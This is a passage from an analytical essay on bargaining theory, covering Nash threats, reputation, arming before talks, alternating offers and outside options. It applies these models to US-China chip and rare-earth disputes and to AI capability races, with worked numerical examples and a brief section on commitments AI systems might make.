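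The trade example shows why Nash's threats do well in such a contest. All payoffs here are yearly amounts. The leader demands 53.5, the follower demands 55, and both cut trade while they wait. The leader could accept 45 but gets only 4 during the dispute, so it gives up 41 a year by refusing. The follower could accept 46.5 but gets −3, so it gives up 49.5 a year. They are arguing over the same 8.5 units, but the follower loses more by waiting.

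To keep the follower willing to wait, the leader must concede at a rate of 49.5/8.5, or about 5.8 times the interest rate. The corresponding rate for the follower is only 41/8.5, or about 4.8 times the interest rate. Each month without a concession is therefore stronger evidence of stubbornness for the leader than for the follower. In equilibrium, the two sides must become certain of each other's stubbornness at the same time, so the follower, whose reputation for stubbornness builds more slowly, must concede immediately with some probability. That probability approaches one as stubborn parties become very rare. If the leader were the greedy one, it would have to make this immediate concession instead.

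Each party can therefore get nearly its Nash share by demanding exactly that share and carrying out its Nash threat while it waits. As the chance that a party is stubborn goes to zero, the predicted division approaches 53.5–46.5. Abreu and Pearce show that essentially the same result holds when the stubborn strategies change over time or respond to what the other party does.

Their model largely avoids Selten's objection because the threat is a policy in force during the talks. It lowers the impasse payoff, which a party receives until there is an agreement. A follower that resumed trade would reveal that it was only pretending to be stubborn, and could then expect no more than the leader had already offered. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, derive the same solution by developing a suggestion Nash made but did not pursue.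 They too conclude that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in a repeated game than in Nash's original game.

The result depends on two assumptions that states may not meet. The first is that contracts are enforceable, but no court can make the United States or China keep a promise about AI. The second, made in the 2007 paper, is that a stubborn party truthfully announces its strategy at the start. Wolitzky (2011) allowed for stubborn types that others cannot immediately tell apart. Under suitable assumptions about how common each type is, almost any efficient division is then possible again, as long as each side gets at least what it could guarantee itself. In the trade example, the leader can guarantee itself 8 and the follower 0, so the leader's share could be almost anything from 8 to 100. Reputation can make a threat believable even when carrying it out would hurt the party that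 made it, but it leads to Nash's figures only under fairly specific beliefs about who might be stubborn.

### Commitments that AI systems could make

AI systems might be able to bind themselves in ways that people cannot. DiGiovanni (2026) suggests several methods in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. Developers could fine-tune a system to follow a certain bargaining policy, and the other side could check this with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. A system could also hand over its remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. If the follower's AI could prove that it would cut trade after failed talks, the leader could no longer dismiss the threat as irrational.

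The commitments can also be conditional. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI called Alice demands everything if it can prove that its counterpart, Bob, would eventually accept. Otherwise it insists on at least half and fights if they disagree. Alice's demand therefore depends on Bob's policy, whereas a human negotiator who publicly rules out any compromise may be unable to back down.

Better prediction does not necessarily help the party that has it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that people may benefit if an AI can predict them perfectly but they cannot predict it, because they can commit first and the AI will know that they mean it. The AI could respond by refusing to learn what they have committed to. DiGiovanni describes an agent that shuts off information about the other's commitments to show that those commitments cannot influence it. If both agents do this, each may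 commit to a demand the other will not accept. A leader that insists on 60 and a follower that insists on 50 would then end up with 4 and −3.

DiGiovanni's argument supports Nash's assumption that threats can bind, but not his prediction about the outcome. DiGiovanni's model assumes that the agents' commitments are fully credible, that neither has private information about the dispute and that only two agents interact, but it doesn't assume that they reach an equilibrium. It leaves out the choices of the agents' developers. It also describes what advanced systems might be able to do, without any experiment showing that they can.

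### Baselines without threats

The threat point might be a poor starting point for cooperation even if threats were perfectly credible. Treutlein considers agents who are too far apart to communicate or affect each other, and who cooperate because they expect similar agents elsewhere to do the same. He doubts that threats matter in that setting, and two of his objections also apply to ordinary bargaining. First, people often cannot commit to actions against their own interests. Second, even if they can, he thinks it reasonable that a rational agent would refuse to give in to coercion, and so would not measure the gains from a deal against the threatened outcome.

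The threat point can leave a party worse off than if negotiations had never been possible. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players get 3 each if they pursue their own interests. The second can threaten an action that lowers its own payoff by 1 and the first player's by 6. In the resulting agreement, the first player gets 2.5 and the second gets 4.75. The same would happen in the trade example if the deal were smaller, with a total of 32 instead of 100. The leader would then get 16 + 3.5 = 19.5, less than the 20 it would have if both sides simply kept trading.

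An alternative disagreement point is the payoffs the parties would get if each did what was best for itself, without trying to influence the bargain. In the trade example these are 20 and 10, and the deal is 55–45. This baseline can fail with more than two parties. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players acting separately get 5, 5 and 15. The first two can guarantee themselves 8 each by working together, which leaves the third with at most 5. No agreement can give the first two players 8 each and the third 15, so under any agreement either the pair or the third player has a reason to leave.

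Treutlein therefore proposes a different baseline, in which each player gets the most it can secure for itself when the others choose the efficient agreements among themselves that are worst for it. This lowers the third player's baseline from 15 to 5. Others may still harm a player as a side effect of pursuing their own aims, but they cannot use actions whose only purpose is to hurt it. Other rules ignore threats altogether.

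To use any of these baselines, the parties must agree on what counts as a threat. Treutlein notes that the line between extortion and fair trade depends on which outcome one takes as the default. An export ban is a threat if the default is that both states keep trading, but if a state is free to keep its technology to itself, offering to sell it is a concession.

### Chip and rare-earth controls in 2025 and 2026

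The United States and China exchanged threats of this kind in 2025 over chips and rare earths, which are metals used in magnets for motors, missiles and electronics. In April, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets containing them. The same month, the US government barred Nvidia from selling its H20 chip in China without a licence.

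Both measures hurt the side that imposed them. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, so its own producers lost sales. But the damage to the other side could be much larger, because a car needs only a few inexpensive magnets and cannot leave the factory without them. Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week because it had run out of magnets. This fits the condition that a good threat should hurt the other side more than the side that makes it.

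In late May, the United States also restricted sales of chip-design software to China. After talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up its rare-earth licences, and the United States lifted the software restrictions. In July, the US government told Nvidia it would license H20 sales again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked this decision to the agreement on rare-earth magnets, which is unusually direct evidence that at least one chip restriction had served as a bargaining tool.

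A second exchange began on 29 September, when the Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October, China announced licensing rules for five more rare-earth elements and for some goods made abroad with Chinese materials. The next day, Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and controls on critical software. When he met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, China agreed to suspend its October controls for a year, and the United States agreed to suspend the ownership rule for a year and halve one of its tariffs. The tariff increase and much of the new Chinese regime had not yet taken effect, so these threats did relatively little damage. Nash's model predicts this outcome, in which both sides threaten damaging measures, reach an agreement and do not carry the threats out.

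The events of April to June fit Nash's model less well, since both sides carried out their threats and suffered losses before they settled. Abreu and Pearce's model fits better because the parties act on their threats while they wait. But when stubborn parties are rare, it predicts that one side will usually concede almost immediately, so it does not explain why the two sides returned to the same dispute several times. Both governments may also have been unsure how much damage the other could bear, and neither model includes that uncertainty.

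Using a threat can also weaken it. In July 2025, the US Defense Department agreed to invest in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price, which could make China's rare-earth controls less effective. China's attempt to replace Nvidia's chips with its own could weaken American chip controls in the same way. Garcia Herrero's advice to hold off on new rare-earth controls therefore makes sense, since a control held in reserve still affects the talks. Washington, by contrast, tightened its chip rules on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

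It is impossible to tell from these events which side gained from its threats, because no one knows what deal they would have made without any, and the same talks covered tariffs, farm purchases and drug enforcement. In December 2025, several weeks after the South Korean summit, Washington decided to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chip. The US government was to receive 25% of the revenue, so the decision may have had little to do with rare earths. Washington has limited China's access to the most advanced US chips since 2022 on grounds of national security. If it would keep those limits whatever China offered, they are part of the no-deal payoffs and are not threats. The ownership rule looks more like a threat because Washington traded it away within six weeks. China suspended its October controls before much of the new regime took effect, so it is unclear whether Beijing would have enforced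 them in full.

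## Whether building threat capacity before talks pays

In Nash's model, the parties choose among threats they already have, but states can also pay to acquire new ones. Threat capacity means resources or abilities, built before the talks, that raise a party's own no-deal payoff or lower the other side's. The American investment in the rare-earth producer MP Materials and China's attempt to build its own AI chips both cost money well before any deal and change what would happen without one. A faster AI programme can raise a state's own no-deal payoff and lower its rival's, if it makes the state less dependent on that rival and more likely to win a dispute with it. But a threat that works can still be a bad investment, because the party pays for the capacity whether or not it signs a deal.

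### Spending first, then bargaining

Suppose two equally capable sides can divide S if they agree. Before the talks, side 1 spends g₁ on threat capacity and side 2 spends g₂. If the talks fail, they fight over the total, whether by war, a trade conflict or an open race. The conflict destroys a fraction k of S, and the winner takes what survives, (1 − k)S. A contest function is a formula that turns both sides' spending into each side's chance of prevailing. The simplest one makes side 1's chance equal to its share of all the spending:

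p = g₁/(g₁ + g₂).

The no-deal payoffs are therefore p(1 − k)S for side 1 and (1 − p)(1 − k)S for side 2. They leave out the spending, since neither side can recover it by the time the talks begin. Under the half-the-difference formula, a settlement gives side 1

S/2 + (1 − k)S(p − ½),

and it keeps this amount minus g₁.

Each side goes on spending until one more unit of threat capacity brings exactly one more unit in the deal. An extra unit raises side 1's chance of winning by g₂/(g₁ + g₂)², so it stops where

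(1 − k)S × g₂/(g₁ + g₂)² = 1.

Side 2's condition is the same with g₁ on top. Both hold only if the two sides spend the same amount, g, and the left-hand side then becomes (1 − k)S/(4g). Each side therefore spends

g = (1 − k)S/4.

If S is 100 and conflict destroys a fifth of it (k = 0.2), each side spends 20 on threat capacity. Each would get 40 without a deal. They divide the 100 equally, and each keeps 30 after subtracting what it spent. If neither had spent anything, they would also have divided the 100 equally, and each would have kept 50.

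Neither side gains by being the only one to stop spending. A side that spends nothing against a rival's 20 would certainly lose a conflict. Its no-deal payoff would be 0 and its rival's 80, so it would get only 10 from the deal. Spending 20 raises its share by 40, from 10 to 50, but this only offsets the rival's equal spending.

Each side also has a reason to break a promise to spend less. Suppose the two sides agree to spend 5 each, which would leave each with 45. If one of them spends 15 instead, it would win a conflict three times in four, so it gets 70 in the deal and keeps 55 after its spending. The other side keeps 25. The model assumes that the parties can enforce a contract to divide the gains but not one to limit their spending.

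### Why an expected settlement doesn't reduce the spending

The model is a simple case of one that the economist Stergios Skaperdas presents in *Bargaining versus Fighting* (2006), in which two sides arm and then choose between war and a negotiated division. He notes that the framework can also describe litigation and lobbying. If the sides divide what they contest by a standard symmetric rule such as Nash's, each arms exactly as much as it would if it expected to fight.

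One more percentage point in the chance of winning is worth 0.8 units to a side whether the two sides fight or settle. If they fight, it adds 1% of the surviving 80 units to that side's expected payoff. If they settle, it raises the side's no-deal payoff by 0.8 and lowers its rival's by 0.8. The difference between the two payoffs grows by 1.6, and the side's settlement share rises by half of that, or 0.8.

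A settlement still leaves both sides better off than a fight. If they fought, each side would expect to get 40 and keep 20 after its spending, compared with 30 if they settle. Settling saves the 20 units that conflict would have destroyed, but the two sides have already spent a combined 40.

What does reduce the spending is a more destructive conflict, because the winner would have less to collect.

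| Fraction destroyed in conflict (k) | Each side spends | Each keeps if they settle | Each expects to keep if they fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45 | 5 |

The prospect of a terrible conflict can therefore benefit two sides that settle, and it can benefit them on average even if talks sometimes fail. If the chance of failure is 20%, each side expects to keep 28 when conflict would destroy a fifth of the total and 37 when it would destroy four-fifths. Greater destructiveness hurts them on average only if talks fail more than half the time. This calculation includes only the two sides' own losses, but a war or an AI disaster would harm many others.

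Skaperdas adds that high costs of war widen the range of divisions both sides would prefer to fighting, and he thinks the severity of nuclear war helped prevent one. His model also allows for settlements that require more arming than war would. If the two sides divided the full 100 in proportion to their chances of winning, without subtracting what war would destroy, each would spend 25 on arms, compared with 20 under war. If the division didn't depend on those chances, neither side would have a reason to arm.

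### When one side is stronger

The model can also reproduce the case in which the leader's no-deal payoff is 20 and the follower's is 10. Suppose conflict would destroy 70 of the 100 units, and each unit the leader spends counts for twice as much as one of the follower's. Each side then spends about 6.7, and the leader would win a conflict two times in three. Those odds produce the no-deal payoffs above and a 55–45 deal. After spending, the leader keeps 48.3 and the follower keeps 38.3. Two equally strong sides would each spend 7.5, because extra capacity changes the odds most when the contest is close.

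Schaller and Skaperdas (2019), in *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments*, found that spending before a negotiation is highest between equals in a more detailed model too. In that model, each side first invests in lasting capacity, such as weapons or a legal team, and puts in further effort only if it has to fight. They also found that a much stronger side may prefer to fight.

Suppose the leader's efforts are three times as effective as the follower's, and past investments have a moderate effect on each side's fighting strength (an exponent of one half in the model). If the two expect to bargain over 100 units, each invests 9.4. The leader gets 75 in the deal and keeps 65.6 after subtracting its investment. If they are committed to fighting, the leader invests 8.1 and the follower only 0.9, and each uses another 9 in the fight. The leader would win nine times in ten, so it expects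 to keep 72.9, which is 7.3 more than by bargaining. The follower expects to keep almost nothing, compared with 15.6 in a deal.

The follower's investment explains the difference. A follower that expects to fight has little reason to prepare, since it will probably lose and would have to spend more to use what it has built. If it expects to bargain, the same capacity improves its terms without further spending. The prospect of talks therefore raises the two sides' combined investment from 9 to about 19. The leader can avoid this only by ruling out talks before either side invests. That commitment must be binding, because both sides gain by settling once they have invested.

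This result probably applies to few disputes between nuclear powers. The model assumes that conflict destroys nothing, and in this example the leader would do better by bargaining if conflict destroyed more than about 13% of the prize. The laboratory evidence on unequal strength is mixed. Schaller and Skaperdas report that Sieberg and colleagues (2013) found no more conflict between unequal players than between equal ones, while Kimbrough and colleagues (2014) found some extra conflict, but less than theory predicted. Neither experiment tested investment before talks.

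### When the spending never ends

Assuming one round of spending and one deal is optimistic for rival states, which usually have to maintain their threat capacity for as long as the rivalry lasts. Skaperdas also examines the case of continuing rivalry, in which the two sides arm in each period and then either divide the contested resource or fight over it. After a war, the winner permanently keeps whatever survives and neither side needs to arm again.

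Suppose the resource yields 100 units per period, war would permanently reduce this to 80, and both sides value next period's payoff half as much as this period's. Winning a war is then worth 160 in present terms. To win that prize, each side spends 40 on arms every period, which leaves it 10 from its peacetime share of 50. Once the first 40 is spent, peace is worth 60 to each side (50 now plus 10 for all later periods combined), while an even chance of winning a war is worth 80. Both sides therefore fight, even though war destroys a fifth of the yield. They would keep the peace only if war destroyed more than a third.

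The more the two sides care about the future, the more they arm and the more attractive war becomes. In many models of repeated games, by contrast, patient players can sustain cooperation because they fear losing it later. Skaperdas replies that these models show only that cooperation is possible, and that cooperation requires a degree of trust armed rivals seldom have.

Some politicians say that whoever reaches superintelligence first wins everything, which is close to this permanent victory. If they are right, an agreement that divides the gains but leaves both states racing to improve their terms for the next agreement could be unstable. The argument is much weaker if a lead in AI can be lost. A follower that can copy the leader's methods or build its own chips would soon restart the contest, so winning once would be worth far less than 160.

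### Capability that also produces value

An AI system that helps a state in a dispute may also write software or speed up research, whereas an arsenal has few uses apart from fighting and threatening, so the incentives to build them differ.

Suppose each unit that either side spends adds b units to the total they divide, and neither can seize this extra value in a conflict. The side that spends the unit gets half of the extra value through the deal, so the private cost of a unit of threat capacity falls from 1 to 1 − b/2. Each side then spends

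g = (1 − k)S/(4 × (1 − b/2)).

With S = 100, k = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the private cost is 0.75 and each side spends 26.7, a third more than before. The total grows to 126.7, so each side gets 63.3 and keeps 36.7 after its spending. That is more than the 30 each keeps after an ordinary arms race, but less than the 50 each would have kept without racing, because every unit spent adds only half a unit to the total.

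The parties may also be able to keep what they produce without a deal. A company that sells access to its own model, for example, does not need its rival's consent to earn the revenue. Each unit spent then returns the full b to the side that spent it, so the private cost per unit falls to 1 − b. With b = 0.5, each side spends 40 and earns 20 from its systems. It keeps 30, the same as in a race to build weapons with no other use, because the competition for better terms uses up everything the technology produces.

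Racing can also do some good. If b is greater than 1, the two sides together gain from every unit spent. But if they share the benefit equally and have no bargaining advantage to win, neither will spend anything unless b is above 2, because each would bear the full cost of its spending and get only half the return. With b = 1.5, the wish for better terms leads each side to spend 80 and end up with 90. Without that incentive, each would spend nothing and end up with 50. It is unrealistic for every unit to return 1.5 units at that scale, since the best projects come first. But the example shows that a race is wasteful only to the extent that it pushes spending past the point where further spending returns at least its cost.

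This also makes motives hard to judge from outside, because a government that wants economic growth may build the same data centres as one that wants better terms.

### Capability that endangers both sides

The same spending may increase the risk of accidents, misuse or loss of control. Suppose each unit spent by either side causes each side an expected loss of 0.25 units, whether or not they reach a deal. The private cost of a unit rises to 1.25, and each side spends 16 instead of 20. Their combined spending of 32 causes each an expected loss of 8, so each keeps 26, compared with 30 if the technology had been safe. Each side spends a little less because of the expected harm to itself, but it ignores the equal harm to its rival.

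In Tan's model, the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect the decision to race, because a state that holds back expects its rival to deploy an equally dangerous system. Here, each unit of restraint makes both sides safer, so the danger deters racing somewhat. Actual AI development probably lies between the two, since a laboratory that slows down may avoid some accidents while a competitor causes others.

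The danger has a stronger effect if it arises only after the talks fail. Suppose conflict destroys a fifth of the total plus one more percentage point for every unit the two sides have spent. Each side then spends 13.3, conflict would destroy about 47% of the total, and each keeps 36.7. The race is now partly self-defeating, since more capability leaves less for the winner to take. Unreliable AI weapons would mainly pose this kind of danger. An accident while training a model could happen even during successful talks, so the bargaining gives the parties much less reason to avoid it.

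### When racing improves a party's terms

All of these cases follow one test. Racing is worthwhile for a party if it costs less than

½ × (change in its own no-deal payoff − change in its rival's) + ½ × change in S.

In a race for a prize of 30, for example, raising the leader's chance of winning from two-thirds to four-fifths moves the negotiated split from 55–45 to 59–41. The leader gains only if it spends less than 4 on the improvement.

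The follower can cancel this gain by racing too, so racing works best against a rival that lacks the money, chips or time to keep up. In the example with two equal sides and k = 0.2, if one side can spend no more than 5, the other does best to spend 15. It then gets 70 and keeps 55, compared with 50 if neither had spent anything. American chip controls could make racing more attractive to Washington by limiting China's ability to match American spending, though China's own chip programme counteracts this effect.

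A capability also has to be usable in a dispute. An AI industry that runs on imported chips may lose much of its value in a conflict with the country that supplies them. Other capabilities work in a dispute but have little influence on who wins. Skaperdas describes a more general contest function that raises each side's spending to a power m before comparing the two. If m is one half rather than one, a side that spends twice as much as its rival wins 59% of the time instead of 67%, and each side spends 10 in equilibrium instead of 20. If m is close to zero, spending hardly affects the odds, so there is almost no bargaining reason to spend. Nobody knows what m would be for AI. Anyone who believes that small leads decide everything is assuming a high m, and therefore a strong incentive to race.

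Even a usable capability that the rival doesn't match can cost more than it gains. If both sides spend 20 and one raises its spending to 30, that side would win a conflict 60% of the time. Its share of the deal rises from 50 to 58, so it spends 10 more units to gain 8. In the models, each side can also see what the other has built, but a secret capability cannot improve a side's terms until the rival learns of it, and revealing it may help the rival copy or counter it.

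### How strongly people respond to no-deal payoffs

The incentive to race also depends on whether a better no-deal payoff brings a better deal. In a 2013 experiment by Anbarci and Feltovich, agreements responded to changes in no-deal payoffs about half as much as theory predicted. Subjects received those payoffs at random, so they may have felt little right to exploit them. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (2017), Anbarci and Feltovich made subjects work for their no-deal payoffs instead.

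In an experiment at the University of Aberdeen, 176 people, mostly students, bargained in pairs over how to divide £10. Each person first spent five minutes converting strings of letters into numbers with a key, and every correct string added 15p to that person's no-deal payoff. One member of each pair received shorter strings and so usually completed more of them. In about a quarter of the pairs, one person earned a no-deal payoff of more than £5.

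Both partners then saw both no-deal payoffs. Half the subjects made a single demand at the same time as their partner, and the pair received their no-deal payoffs if the two demands totalled more than £10. The others could exchange offers freely for two minutes. In theory, a person's share should rise by 50p for each extra £1 in their own no-deal payoff and fall by 50p for each extra £1 in their partner's, so the sizes of the two effects should add up to 1.

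| Combined response in pairs that agreed (theory predicts 1) | Neither no-deal payoff above £5 | One no-deal payoff above £5 |
|---|---|---|
| One simultaneous demand each | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Free exchange of offers | 0.68 | 0.87 |

Only 0.87 is statistically compatible with the theory (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.02). Much of the shortfall comes from pairs splitting the money equally. When neither person had a no-deal payoff above £5, pairs that agreed chose a 50–50 split 54% of the time with single demands and 42% with free offers. When one person could get more than £5 without a deal, an equal split would have cost that person money, and the figures fell to 5% and 8%. People who had only one chance to make a demand probably chose the obvious equal split because they were afraid of asking for too much.

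Earning the payoff seems to have mattered less. The 2013 experiment, which assigned payoffs at random, found about 40% of the predicted response with single demands and 60% with free offers. Those figures are not far from the results for pairs in which neither person had more than £5, though the comparison is rough because the experiments differed in other ways. *Is earned bargaining power more fully exploited?* (Feltovich, 2019) compared earned and assigned payoffs directly. According to Anbarci and Feltovich, an earlier version of that study found a small but statistically significant increase in the response when people had earned their position.

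Racing to build threat capacity brings less reward when shares in the deal respond weakly to no-deal payoffs. Suppose shares move by only a fraction r of what theory predicts. When r is 0.68, an extra 10 units of no-deal payoff would bring the leader about 3.4 in the deal instead of 5. If both sides know r, each spends r × 20 in the two-stage model, so both are better off when neither can fully exploit its position. Each spends about 13.5 and keeps 36.5 when r is 0.68, but spends 5 and keeps 45 when r is 0.25.

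The agreed split responds much more strongly to a party's no-deal payoff once that payoff exceeds half of the total. A party that raises its payoff from 20 to 30 percent can still accept an equal split as an obvious compromise, but one that goes from 45 to 55 percent would lose by accepting it. A party just below half might therefore gain more from racing to build threat capacity than one far below it.

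The experiment also included a small test of whether people build up a no-deal payoff when the return is low. In half of the rounds there was no bargaining, and each string paid 15p. In the other rounds, a string was worth at most about 7.5p, through better terms, so theory predicts less effort before bargaining. Anbarci and Feltovich found only weak evidence of this. That could mean people overinvest in their bargaining position, but the subjects had little else to do for those five minutes, while a state that spends on AI capability gives up other things. The subjects also couldn't lower their partner's no-deal payoff, and doing so provides half of the reward for spending in the two-stage model.

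Negotiations between governments resemble the free exchange of offers more than a single demand, so a response of 0.68 to 0.87 is a better guide than 0.25. The response could be even higher, because the gains from AI are not a visible sum with an obvious midpoint, unlike the £10 in the experiments. Anbarci and Feltovich suspect that if people received their no-deal payoffs first and then bargained over the remainder, most would split the remainder equally, which would be a full response. Governments may well treat what they already have as their own and negotiate only over what an agreement would add. In that case, the experiments would give little reason to expect less racing than the model predicts.

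## Which fallbacks actually shift the shares

Spending on a better fallback is worthwhile only if that fallback affects the terms of the deal. The calculations so far have mostly used a single no-deal payoff for each party, but talks can fail to produce a deal in several ways. The parties may keep negotiating without result, one of them may leave for good, or an outside event may end the talks. A party's expected payoff can differ between these cases, and these payoffs do not all affect how the gains are divided in the same way.

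Muthoo gives the example of an academic economist who bargains over a wage with one university while holding a fixed offer from another. The first university must at least match the rival offer to hire her, but it is unclear whether it must pay more. The rival offer is an outside option, which is what a party gets by leaving the talks for good and going elsewhere. Using that offer as her no-deal payoff in Nash's formula gives her half of any surplus above it, but modeling the negotiation itself gives a different answer.

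### Rubinstein's alternating offers

The Israeli economist Ariel Rubinstein published such a model in 1982. Two parties take turns proposing a division. The party that receives an offer either accepts it, which ends the game, or rejects it and makes a counteroffer. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, compare this procedure to haggling in a street market. There is no limit on the number of rounds, but both sides lose from delay. Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of the deal to both sides by 10%, and neither side gets anything until they agree.

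In the lecture slides *ECO2030*, Osborne (2018) builds up to this game from simpler ones. If the leader makes the only offer, the follower has to choose between that offer and nothing, so the leader keeps all 100. If the follower can make one counteroffer, it has the advantage because it makes the last offer. It would take the whole deal in the second round, when the deal is worth 90, so the leader has to offer it 90 at once and keeps 10.

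An endless exchange has no last offer. Let x be what the leader keeps when it proposes. If the follower were proposing instead, it would have to offer the leader 0.9x, which is what the leader could get by refusing and waiting a round. The follower would keep 100 − 0.9x. When the leader proposes, the follower therefore accepts only if it gets at least 0.9 times that amount:

100 − x = 0.9 × (100 − 0.9x).

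The leader gets 52.6 and the follower 47.4, and they agree in the first round.

Rubinstein proved that this is the only equilibrium that passes Selten's test for empty threats. Avner Shaked and John Sutton later found a short proof. Let m be the least that the leader could get as proposer in any such equilibrium, and M the most that the follower could get as proposer. The follower can get at most 0.9M by refusing, so m is at least 100 − 0.9M. The leader can get at least 0.9m by refusing, so M is at most 100 − 0.9m. Together, these imply that m is at least 52.6. The same argument with "most" and "least" exchanged shows that the leader can get at most 52.6.

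The leader's extra 2.6 units come from making the first offer, and this advantage shrinks as the parties answer each other faster. If a round of delay reduces the value of the gains by 1% instead of 10%, the leader gets 50.25 units. Without this advantage, two equally patient parties with nothing to fall back on divide the 100 units equally.

### When leaving is a credible threat

Now suppose that either party can leave after refusing an offer, and that the leader could get 20 elsewhere and the follower 10. The leader might threaten to leave unless it gets 55. But it would get about 50 by staying and only 20 by leaving, so the follower can ignore the threat and the deal remains 50–50.

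Raising the leader's outside option to 40 changes nothing, because the leader can still get 50 in the talks. If the option is worth 60, however, the leader would leave rather than accept 50, so the follower has to offer 60. The follower is willing to do so, because the 40 it keeps is better than the 10 it could get elsewhere. It has no reason to offer more, since the leader has no better alternative.

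The outside option principle, as Binmore and colleagues state it, is that an outside option is irrelevant unless it is worth more than the party would get from the bargain without it. If one party has such an option, that party gets exactly the option's value and the other gets the rest. If both do, there is no agreement.

The 55–45 split returns if 20 and 10 are impasse payoffs, which the parties receive while the talks continue. Suppose the deal is worth 100 a year, and until they sign it the leader earns 20 a year and the follower 10. During the delay, a side that refuses an offer loses only the difference between its share and what it earns in the meantime. The equations keep the same form but apply to the gains above 20 and 10, so the parties divide the surplus of 70 equally. Binmore and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a strike, where the relevant payoffs are what the two sides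 receive while it lasts.

| Leader's and follower's fallbacks | Deal if they are impasse payoffs | Deal if they are outside options |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | 55–45 | 50–50 |
| 40 and 10 | 65–35 | 50–50 |
| 60 and 10 | 75–25 | 60–40 |

Each extra unit of impasse payoff brings the leader half a unit in the deal. An extra unit of outside option brings it nothing until the option reaches 50, and a full unit after that. Raising the option from 20 to 60 therefore brings only 10 units, the same as raising it from 60 to 70. A party far below the threshold would have to invest very heavily before it gained anything, while one already above it has a stronger incentive to race than the half-the-difference formula suggests.

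The principle also limits what a party can gain by damaging its rival's alternatives. If the leader could get 60 elsewhere, the follower would gain 10 by reducing that option to 50, and nothing more by reducing it further.

A party may have both kinds of fallback. With impasse payoffs of 20 for the leader and 10 for the follower, the leader can already expect 55 and the follower 45, so an outside option changes the shares only if it is worth more than its holder's expected share.

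### If the talks may collapse

Talks can also end when neither side wants them to, for example after a military incident or a change of government. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) examines impatience and the risk of breakdown as two reasons for bargainers to settle. In the breakdown model, the parties do not mind waiting, but each refusal carries a small chance that the talks will end. If they do, each party gets its collapse payoff.

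As that chance approaches zero, the division approaches the Nash bargaining solution with the collapse payoffs as the disagreement point. If these are 20 and 10, the deal is again 55–45. Even a tiny risk of collapse has this effect because nothing else here discourages either side from refusing an offer. If they split the 100 equally, a collapse would lose the leader 30 and the follower 40, so the leader is in a better position to hold out for more.

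In practice, delay and the risk of collapse both put pressure on the parties. Binmore and colleagues explain that the disagreement point should then be what each party would expect if neither ever gave in. Let r be the yearly rate at which both parties discount the future, and λ the yearly chance of a collapse. If they exchange offers quickly, each party's disagreement payoff is approximately

(r × impasse payoff + λ × collapse payoff)/(r + λ).

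Binmore and colleagues set the impasse payoff to zero, which leaves only the second term in the numerator. Suppose r is 4% and λ, the yearly chance of collapse, is 1%. The impasse payoff then has a weight of 0.8 and the collapse payoff 0.2. Adding 10 units to the impasse payoff raises the leader's share by 4, while adding 10 to the collapse payoff raises it by 1. If λ were also 4%, each would raise it by 2.5.

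An alternative partner can matter even if the leader would never choose to leave the talks. If the talks collapsed by accident and that partner were still available, the leader's payoff would include the partner's value.

### AI investments by kind of fallback

These distinctions take some judgement to apply to AI, because one asset can serve as more than one kind of fallback. The examples below keep the impasse payoffs at 20 for the leader and 10 for the follower, and use the same invented rates of 4% and 1%.

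Revenue from AI services and the military use of AI both continue during the talks, so they are impasse payoffs. Even a small increase in an impasse payoff can improve a party's terms, but only if the party would give up that increase by signing. Revenue that the leader earns with or without a deal does not change what the follower gets. But if the agreement would ban a surveillance system worth 10 a year to the leader, the system raises the leader's share by 4, or by 5 if the leader could also keep using it after the talks collapsed.

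A domestic chip supply helps the follower while export controls remain in force, and it would also help if the talks collapsed and the leader stopped all sales. If the supply adds 10 units in both situations, the follower's share rises by 5 units. The supply works as an outside option only if the follower could do better by abandoning the talks and using its own chips than by taking the deal. China's effort to replace Nvidia's chips could therefore improve its terms well before its own chips are as good as Nvidia's.

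Stockpiles of imported chips or rare-earth magnets also raise the impasse payoff, but only until they run out. At a discount rate of 4%, an extra 10 units for one year is worth about the same as 0.4 units a year forever, so it improves a party's terms by only about 0.2 units a year. A stockpile is worth much more if it lasts until new factories or suppliers can replace the missing goods, or if running out would cause a crisis within weeks. It would also temporarily soften a sudden collapse.

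An alternative coalition is an outside option if the leader has to leave the talks to join it. If the leader could get 40 from an exclusive agreement with other states, making that agreement slightly more valuable would not increase its share. If the leader can work with those states while still negotiating with the follower, the benefits count as an impasse payoff. If those states would join only after the talks collapsed, raising the leader's collapse payoff from 20 to 40 would increase its share by 2.

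A decisive AI system, one powerful enough that the leader no longer needs a deal, would be an outside option once it existed. If leaving the talks to use it were worth 90 to the leader, the follower would have to offer 90. The leader can't yet use an unfinished system this way, but the prospect of finishing it can still affect the terms. Setting aside accidental collapse, suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the leader completes the system during the talks. The talks then end, with payoffs of 90 for the leader and nothing for the follower. This possibility enters the formula the same way a collapse does. It changes the disagreement point from 20 and 10 to 34 and 8, and the deal from 55–45 to 63–37. A yearly chance of 2% would raise the leader's share to 68.3.

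Small advances toward a decisive system can therefore improve the leader's terms, even though small improvements in an outside option would not. This assumes the leader keeps working on the system during the talks and the follower is not building one. If each side had a 1% chance a year of completing a system that would give it 90 and its rival nothing, the leader would get only 53.3, slightly less than if neither side could complete one.

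### Tests of the principle

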